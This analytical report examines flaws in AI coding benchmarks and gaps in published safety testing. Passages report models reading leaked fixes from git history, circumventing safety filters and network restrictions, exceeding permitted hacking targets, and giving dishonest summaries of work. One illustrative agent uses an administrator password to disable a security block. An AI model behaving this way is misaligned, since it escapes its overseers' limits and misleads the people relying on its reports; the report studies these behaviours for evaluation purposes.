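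The results for GPT-5 at high effort show how much depends on these additions and on the budget:

| Tasks and conditions | Solved by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Public tasks, main run | 41.8% |
| Public tasks, at most $2 per task | 25.9% |
| Public tasks, at most $2 per task, without the added requirements and names | 8.4% |
| Commercial tasks | 15.7% |

GPT-5 passed two thirds fewer tasks without the added information. Deng and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. They attribute the low score on the commercial tasks to the difficulty of business software. Leaked solutions to the public tasks could also contribute to the gap between the public and commercial scores, as could the $2 limit if it applied to the commercial run.

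When OpenAI repeated its contamination probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that those scores then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the rise, because it matches GPT-5's result at medium effort with the $2 limit, while the best score in the paper's main run was 43.6 percent, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. From there, the increase is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still large for a benchmark that was meant to last.

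### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI next examined all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

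The faults don't all push scores in the same direction:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The tests insist on details of one particular solution | Too low |
| The description leaves out requirements that the tests check | Too low |
| The description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Too low |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an example from the book catalogue Open Library. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

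A benchmark with 30 percent broken tasks can have a ceiling above 70 percent, because some of those tasks have tests that are too weak, and a model can still pass them. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, or about 69. That leaves about 180 tasks that are unfair to the model, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 75 percent. The AI-assisted review found fewer weak tests (4.1 percent) and implies a ceiling of about 77 percent. Mythos 5 had scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least 36 of the unfair tasks by the engineers' count, or 26 by the AI-assisted review's. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have done this through memory, good guesses or luck, or because the reviewers were too strict.

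OpenAI could have learned of some of these problems sooner. The day after it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a programmer who had audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude posted a warning that the new benchmark was much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The most common fault the audit found was weak tests. One task was to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

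The same audit found a task whose tests required a wrong answer. The software had a rule called "is not one of", which mistakenly did the same as "is one of". The project's programmers later corrected this, but SWE-Bench Pro had copied the tests from before the correction, so a model that implemented the rule properly would fail.

### Solutions copied from the project's history

SWE-Bench Pro had another weakness, unrelated to training data. Programmers use a tool called git to record every change to a project, and a copy of the project normally includes this history. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's software environments contained the full history, including the human fix. A model could therefore look up the answer during the test, and Datacurve found that Claude models had done so.

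The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, ran into the same problem. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents runs in which models searched the project's history for the fix or downloaded a corrected version of the project. CAIS replaced the history with a single starting entry and blocked access to GitHub, but it warns that more capable models may find other ways around the test.

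Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June, a month before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions in this way. It replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark. The Decoder reports that after the change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Claude Fable 5 was first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index and 64 to 84 on the other parts.

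### Did OpenAI drop the tests because rivals were ahead?

OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop both benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench Verified in February with 80.9 percent. By June, Fable 5 had reached 80 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

But OpenAI's behaviour in February doesn't fit this explanation well. Latent Space points out that OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench Pro when even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher on that test than OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had wanted only to escape an unflattering comparison, it would probably have chosen a different replacement.

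People outside OpenAI had independently found most of the faults. The 100-task audit came five months before OpenAI's own, and Artificial Analysis acted a month before OpenAI's audit. Anthropic, which led on both benchmarks and had the most to lose, reported signs of memorisation in both. Datacurve is less neutral because it was promoting a competing benchmark, but CAIS confirmed that models could read the solutions in the project history.

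The faults are therefore real, whatever OpenAI's motives were, though its motives could have influenced when it looked for them. OpenAI also left open how much of Anthropic's lead came from broken tasks. Fable 5 solved about 156 more tasks than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the two reviews classed 170 to 180 tasks as unfair. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the lead using only the sound tasks. The answer isn't clear from other tests either. The two models were only a point apart on the revised Artificial Analysis index, but on the hardest part of FrontierCode, Anthropic reports 29.3 percent for Fable 5 and 5.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

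### Do private or new tasks solve the problem?

OpenAI now wants benchmarks written by experienced developers instead of collected from old pull requests. DeepSWE works this way. According to *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, people wrote its tasks from scratch for 91 projects in five programming languages, so no model can have seen the solutions before the benchmark came out. This protection starts to wear off once the tasks and solutions are public.

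Keeping the tasks private should protect them for longer, but not completely. Anthropic describes FrontierCode's tasks as derived from real pull requests in open-source projects. Cognition can hide the task list and the grading rules, but the original code changes are public, so models may have trained on them or may find them online. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, models have internet access during FrontierCode, so a scanner checks the record of each attempt for signs of copying. If it finds only unclear signs in an attempt that passed, an AI judge reviews the evidence. An attempt scores zero if the model looked up the original pull request. These checks catch copying during the test, but not solutions that the model remembers from training.

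Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Scale AI made the 858 held-out tasks to mirror the public ones, so they probably contain similar mistakes.

Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that Ganhotra discusses, records when each problem appeared, so testers can choose problems newer than the model's training data. This deals well with memorisation, but new tasks need as much checking as old ones, so the checking has to continue as long as tasks are being replaced.

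Frequent replacement also makes it hard to follow progress over time. The Artificial Analysis index started in May 2026 with a version of SWE-Bench Pro and switched to DeepSWE in June, FrontierCode 1.1 in October and a version of FrontierCode 2.0 in November. A model's score from May can't be compared with one from November unless somebody reruns the older model.

A benchmark's owner could combine the advantages of public and private tasks by publishing a random sample for anyone to inspect, keeping the rest private and letting an independent auditor see everything. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, that would suggest contamination. SWE-Bench Pro also has public and private tasks, but they come from different projects, so its public tasks aren't a random sample.

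Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, which would help with both public and private benchmarks. He points to two disclosures that developers already make: a note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that reads "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can tell from such notes that a score may be too high, but not by how much. A second score on a cleaner set of tasks would be more useful, and for SWE-bench Verified it would take very little work. If OpenAI published its list of the 82 tasks it considers flawed, Anthropic could report Fable 5's score on the other 418 without running the model again, because it already knows which tasks the model solved.

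## Which safety properties are missing from published results?

Developers test most of the main safety properties and publish many of the results. Readers usually can't compare these results across companies, because each developer relies mostly on its own tests. A few properties, such as the protection of private information, have little published testing.

### An almost empty table

Stanford HAI checked what developers had reported for seven leading models from 2025, looking for nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks:

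| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Across the seven models, developers report 36 of 63 possible results on capability benchmarks and 5 of 63 on responsible AI benchmarks. Capability reporting is patchy, since three of the models have results for a third of the benchmarks or fewer. But even the developers that report capability results most fully omit nearly all of the responsible AI results.

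Six of the nine responsible AI benchmarks cover most of the ground:

- BBQ tests for social bias, partly with questions that the text doesn't answer. An invented example: "An old man and a young man are waiting at a bank. Which of them forgot his password?" A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.
- HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, including when the user tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.
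- SimpleQA asks short factual questions and separates wrong answers from cases where the model declines to answer.
- WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
- Cybench sets hacking challenges.

WMDP and Cybench measure dangerous capabilities, so a high score shows only that a model could do more harm. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 87 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 61 percent for human experts. xAI removed the model's safeguards for this test, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would answer such questions for customers.

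### Checking the table against the system cards

Stanford HAI's table omits that WMDP result and leaves every other cell for Grok 4.1 empty. The same card also reports 39 percent on Cybench and a result for MakeMeSay, another of the nine benchmarks, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. Grok 4.1 never succeeded. The model therefore has results on three of the nine benchmarks, as many as Claude Opus 4.5, so Stanford HAI is wrong to say that only Claude has more than two. Adding these results raises the number of filled cells from 5 to 8 of 63, which is still very low.

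GPT-5.2's one tick is for StrongREJECT, but OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an adapted version of the test. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its own examples of forbidden requests and graded the answers against its own policies. To make the test harder, it also removed examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. The slower, reasoning version of GPT-5.2 gave a safe response 97.5 percent of the time and the faster version 87.8 percent. OpenAI attributes some of the faster version's errors to the grading and the rest to the model, which seems to have got worse at refusing some requests for help with illegal activity. Neither figure can be compared with another company's score on the standard StrongREJECT.

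GPT-5.2's blank cells are also misleading, because a blank cell shows only that the developer didn't report that benchmark. GPT-5.2 has no tick for BBQ, but OpenAI ran a different bias test with over 600 prompts, in which the user gives a typically male or female name and a grader looks for stereotypes in how the answers differ. It also has no tick for SimpleQA, but OpenAI measured its factual errors on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

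The card for Claude Opus 4.5 does include BBQ and Cybench, along with many tests outside the nine, such as whether the model would sabotage a company's code. Anthropic writes in the card that it left capabilities sections out of its previous five cards to focus on safety. It put capability results in the launch announcements instead. A reader who sees only the announcements will therefore underestimate how much safety testing Anthropic publishes.

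Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. But it complains that developers rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks, and the individual cards confirm this.

### What the familiar benchmarks cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that could contribute to serious risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for these in the questions of six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of the 194,955 questions with any listed capabilities or propensities it tested. The model's labels agreed well with experts' hand labels on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where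 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The coverage is extremely uneven:

| Item on the EU list | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Operating without human oversight | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
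| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Two propensities also have no questions: colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's questions counted as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues call this a share of the relevant questions, but by their own counts it is a share of all questions. The figure overstates how thoroughly the benchmarks cover factuality, because most of the questions are from MMLU, where the method treats any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. MMLU doesn't offer "I don't know" as an answer, and Prandi and colleagues concede that their method confuses ignorance with making things up. Of the six benchmarks, only TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, was designed to draw out false statements.

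The raw counts are also inflated, because the study counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, which has about 15,900. The usual download contains 15,858 exam questions and 99,842 training questions taken from other tests, which add up to exactly 115,700. About half the questions in the study are therefore not used in any MMLU score that developers report. This hardly affects the 61.6 percent average, because each of the six benchmarks counts equally toward it. Whatever the true share for MMLU, the average would be between 49 and 66 percent.

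Some labels are also hard to believe. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam tests expert knowledge. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from that exam, so the good overall agreement is only weak evidence that these labels are accurate.

The zeros are more reliable, since removing the extra questions couldn't raise them. But they partly depend on which benchmarks the team chose. It left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because it considered them less relevant to safety, but a test of automated AI research would almost certainly involve code. It also left out the confidential evaluations that some developers commission from organisations such as METR. The study is therefore good evidence that exams like MMLU don't test whether a model would evade oversight, but not that nobody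 tests for this.

### Why developers leave some results out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, rating each from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report gets 0 if it doesn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. A typical row in a launch table would earn a 2.

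These are the average scores of six large developers on five of the topics:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Unequal performance between groups | Privacy | Energy and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
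| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other two topics are financial costs and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Only 8 percent of the reports covered working conditions. These two topics and energy use concern how a company makes and runs a model, so they aren't safety properties in the sense of how the model behaves. They still help explain why companies stop publishing some information.

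The average score for reporting on energy and emissions fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The trend for bias is less clear. Meta reported detailed bias tests for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest, and Reuel and colleagues see similar declines at Google and Anthropic. But the average bias score across all developers was 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest in more than two years. Each quarter covers only a handful of models from a changing mix of companies, so one quarter's average is weak evidence of a trend.

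The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and an offensive answer can embarrass a company. Others blamed a lack of staff and good methods.

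Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each motive is, and some interviewees described the industry rather than their own employer. But the energy figures support their accounts. Measuring a model's energy use didn't become harder after 2022, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the decline in reporting.

Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources published after the models' release, most of them by outsiders. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for first-party reports. Much of this difference probably comes from how the team collected its sources. It found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias would contain details about bias, while a release report gets a zero for every topic it omits. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. The study excluded joint evaluations on subjects such as biological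 weapons, so it can't show whether reporting on dangerous capabilities has declined too.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, also suggests a decline, with the average score falling from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Six companies scored lower than the year before. Their drops ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and OpenAI fell by 14.

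Only about ten of the 100 criteria concern risks and the measures against them, so the total score is a poor guide to safety reporting. A more relevant finding is that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found the same problem with capability evaluations.

### What the system cards contain

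The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has 107 pages on risks and safety and 43 on capabilities. The Grok 4.1 card, by contrast, is six pages long, including references. These two and the GPT-5.2 card include the following tests:

| Property | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual hallucinations, overconfidence | Factual errors on realistic prompts | None |
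| Honesty | MASK, uncritical reporting of flawed results | Deception in real use and when tools are broken | MASK, sycophancy |
| Refusing harmful requests | Single requests and long conversations, malicious use of agents | Eleven categories of content, adapted StrongREJECT | Several thousand private prompts, AgentHarm |
| Resisting prompt injection | Outside attackers, attacks that adapt to the model | Two in-house tests | AgentDojo |
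| Bias | BBQ, political even-handedness | Stereotypes linked to the user's name | None |
| Evading oversight | SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena | Sandbagging | None |
| Automated AI research | In-house tasks and measures | Four tests, including MLE-Bench | None |
| Privacy | No separate section | One category of forbidden content | None |

(Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.)

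This extensive testing includes two of the three capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability and alignment, and Anthropic's card includes the results.

MASK is the only named test in the table that two of the developers share. It has 1,000 questions and compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says when pressured to lie. Grok 4.1's reasoning version lied on 49 percent of the questions. Readers could compare that with Claude's result if both companies ran and scored the test the same way.

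Developers do publish results that make a new model look worse. Customers would want to know these results, but companies that only wanted to advertise would have left them out. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than its predecessor but hallucinates slightly more, and that it stated answers confidently in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure. One OpenAI test leaves out the images that a question refers to and insists on a particular form of answer, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8 percent of the time, up from 34.3 percent for GPT-5.1. In real use, however, OpenAI found that deception had fallen from 7.7 to 1.6 percent. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, the lying rate on MASK rose from 43 to 49 percent, and sycophancy rose from 7 to 19 percent.

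More recent cards also rely heavily on in-house tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* says the company uses its tests of forbidden content and deception mainly to check whether a new model is worse than the last one. In-house tests suit that purpose well, since OpenAI can update them whenever its models start scoring too high. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses the same private set of harmful requests as the company's earlier cards. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on factuality and AI research, which the Grok 4.1 card lacked.

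While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier results on its private, six-language set of harmful requests came only from the English prompts. xAI disclosed this and warned that the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Until then, readers of the earlier model cards had no reason to doubt their figures.

Some safety results are also published only after the model is released. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted on 17 July 2025 that the model was available without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, so people who started using Grok 4 in July did so without it.

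Reporting is even sparser for most open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2 percent of the models had some safety information. But the researchers measured coverage largely by searching for keywords, so even a passing mention could count. They found that many safety sections give only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe a test or a result. More popular models didn't have better safety documentation.

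### Untested, unpublished or not comparable

When a safety result is missing from a comparison, the developer may not have run a test, may have run one and kept the result private, or may have published the result in a form that can't be compared. Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer didn't test something. The evidence nevertheless points to different explanations for different properties:

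| Property | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Published, but not comparable |
| Refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks | Published, but not comparable |
| Resisting prompt injection | Published, but not comparable |
| Honesty under pressure | Published, and comparable if developers run MASK the same way |
| Evading oversight and automated AI research | Published by some developers, but not comparable |
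| Bias | Published by some developers, but not comparable; unpublished or untested by others |
| Privacy | Probably little tested |
| Self-replication and collusion between AI systems | Untested or unpublished |

Published factuality results can mislead when compared directly, because developers and testers define hallucination rates differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in five areas, including law and finance, when it could search the web. Stanford HAI reprints a rate of 89 percent for the later GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI looked for errors in answers to ordinary requests, while Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

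Factuality is also easier to compare across models than most safety properties, because AA-Omniscience tests 26 models on the same questions. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known outside evaluators mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics, so they seldom supply the missing safety comparisons.

Two results with the same name may come from different tests. OpenAI and xAI both report ProtocolQA, a set of questions about failed biology experiments. xAI used the original multiple-choice questions, on which human experts score 79 percent. OpenAI turned 108 of them into questions without answer choices, and the median expert scored 42 percent. All three developers in the table above also test for prompt injection, but OpenAI's two tests use attacks drawn from the same data as the model's training. OpenAI says these tests don't show how well the model would resist new kinds of attack.

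Anthropic and OpenAI publish bias results, though from different tests. But the Grok 4.1 card contains no bias test, and readers can't tell whether xAI ran one. The interviewee who admitted to downplaying bias also said their company considers it "to a reasonable extent", which suggests that some developers know more than they publish.

Energy use is the clearest example of information that companies have but don't publish, though it isn't a safety property. Developers reported it in detail a few years ago, and they still know, at least roughly, how much computing they use.

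Lack of testing more plausibly explains the missing privacy results. Reuel and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of reliable methods, which would make testing difficult even for a willing developer. The "personal data" category in the GPT-5.2 card checks whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's policy on such data, not whether someone could extract private details that the model memorised in training.

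The zeros in Prandi and colleagues' study also have different explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of automated AI research, and Anthropic publishes tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, so published results cover those two properties even though the familiar benchmarks don't. Neither company's card has a section on self-replication or on collusion between AI systems. A developer could have tested for either one privately or as a small part of a broader test, but only the developer could confirm that.

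## How does the design of these tests leave safety properties out?

Readers would learn little about safety from MMLU and SWE-bench even if every developer reported them in full. Both tests mark each answer right or wrong and average the marks. The resulting scores are easy to compare, but they leave out nearly everything about how the model reached its answer and what it did when it had no good answer.

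### Guessing costs nothing

Suppose a test asks in what year a small bridge opened. A model's best guess is 1931, and it is 30 percent sure. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The expected score for guessing is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

and the score for abstaining is 0, so the model should guess. It should guess even if it is only 1 percent sure. But if a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score for guessing falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

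*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a test awards only 1 or 0 and gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine are scored this way, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

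The effect on a launch table can be large. Imagine two models that take a test of 1,000 questions. Both know the answers to 600, and on the other 400 their best guess is right 30 percent of the time. One abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 720 |
| Wrong | 0 | 280 |
| "I don't know" | 400 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% |

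The guessing model leads by 12 points, and nothing in an accuracy score reveals the 280 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues would state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some school exams, such as India's JEE, also deduct points for wrong answers.

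The paper also argues that hallucinations persist because developers tune their models to do well on tests scored by accuracy. This is plausible, but the paper proves only which behaviour scores best, not how much of today's hallucination comes from this tuning. Some false answers would arise without any tests. By the paper's analysis, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained just to predict text should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

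### A test that charges for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis built to distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no web access or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the energy content of a short ton of coal coke, in million British thermal units, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

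The benchmark's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of a model's answers that are false. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The cautious model in the example above would have a hallucination rate of 0 percent and a net score of 60. The guessing model would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent and a net score of 44, so the ranking reverses.

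Real models produced similar results in 2025. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36 percent, but the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused to answer anything would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the net score.

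Since then, models have learned much more, but they haven't become consistently better at admitting ignorance:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy and the hallucination rate both rose, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the two changes cancelled out in the net score. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The page gives Fable 5.2's accuracy and its net score of 67, and the other two figures follow from these. Artificial Analysis also found that Claude Opus 5 was 7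 points more accurate than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent.

Other developers' models have moved the other way. According to Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates as low as 4 percent, which shows that a developer can train a leading model to abstain even though most benchmarks still reward guessing. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is at 8 percent.

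Accuracy scoring therefore fully explains why an MMLU score gives no information about honesty under uncertainty, but it explains less well why models bluff. MMLU results didn't have to omit this kind of honesty, since the original paper measured calibration as well as accuracy.

### The grader sees only the patch

In the hypothetical calendar library introduced at the start, a function miscounted the days in date ranges that crossed the end of February in a leap year. Suppose the instructions also tell the model to stay inside the project's folder and not to change any security settings.

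One agent reads the function, corrects the leap-year rule, runs the project's tests and submits a two-line patch. Another agent finds that the tests won't run because a software package is missing and the computer blocks downloads. It searches the rest of the machine, finds an administrator's saved password, uses it to switch off the block and downloads the package. Then it submits the same two-line patch.

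SWE-bench grades only the patch, and the patches are identical, so both agents get full credit. An agent could break its instructions in this way on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified without lowering its score.

Real models sometimes behave like the second agent. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the replies it monitored. Like the agent in the invented example, which only aims to fix the bug, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

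The consequences can extend beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in an incident centred on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, according to Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI then designed a test around the incident, with difficult or impossible hacking tasks. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48.2 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Sol's success rate on the ordinary version of ExploitGym did not show this behaviour.

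Models can also misreport what they did, and SWE-bench doesn't grade the summaries they give users. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied, which cites the Fable 5 system card. That is a major improvement for anyone who relies on such summaries, but it wouldn't change a SWE-bench score.

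These rates range from under 0.01 to 65 percent because they cover different behaviours in very different situations, so they don't give an overall rate of cheating. But they show that cheating is common enough to be worth grading.

Tests can grade some safety properties automatically. Artificial Analysis runs a version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, that credits only the objectives a model completes without breaking the task's rules. Its version of Harvey's legal benchmark gives no credit for a document that contains a serious invented fact, even if the document meets every other requirement. SWE-bench could also check for broken rules, since the scaffold can record every command the model runs. But someone would first have to write rules for each task, because the bug reports that SWE-bench draws on don't include any.

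Combining success and good conduct in one score also loses information. GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, but the score doesn't show whether the model lost the other 31 points because it couldn't do the tasks or because it broke rules. A customer would want to know this before deciding how much access to give the model.

### One failure in ten thousand

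Suppose an agent does something harmful, such as deleting files it had no permission to touch, in one of every 10,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, that comes to 100 harmful acts. The chance of seeing at least one in a test of 500 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5 percent. A test the size of SWE-bench Verified would therefore miss the problem 19 times out of 20, even if someone read the record of every run. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, a tester would need about 30,000 tasks.

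If the failure did appear, it would hardly affect the average. One task out of 500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, whether the model failed it by wiping a database or by overlooking a leap year. If the model wiped the database but its patch still passed the tests, the score wouldn't change at all.

A rate of one in 10,000 is in the range that Anthropic found for Opus 5, though most of those attempts probably did no harm. Anthropic's figure is per reply, and an agent may produce a hundred replies in one long task. If each reply had an independent 0.01 percent chance of containing such an attempt, about 1 percent of those tasks would contain at least one. The true rate could be lower, because Anthropic says "fewer than", or higher, because monitoring may miss some attempts.

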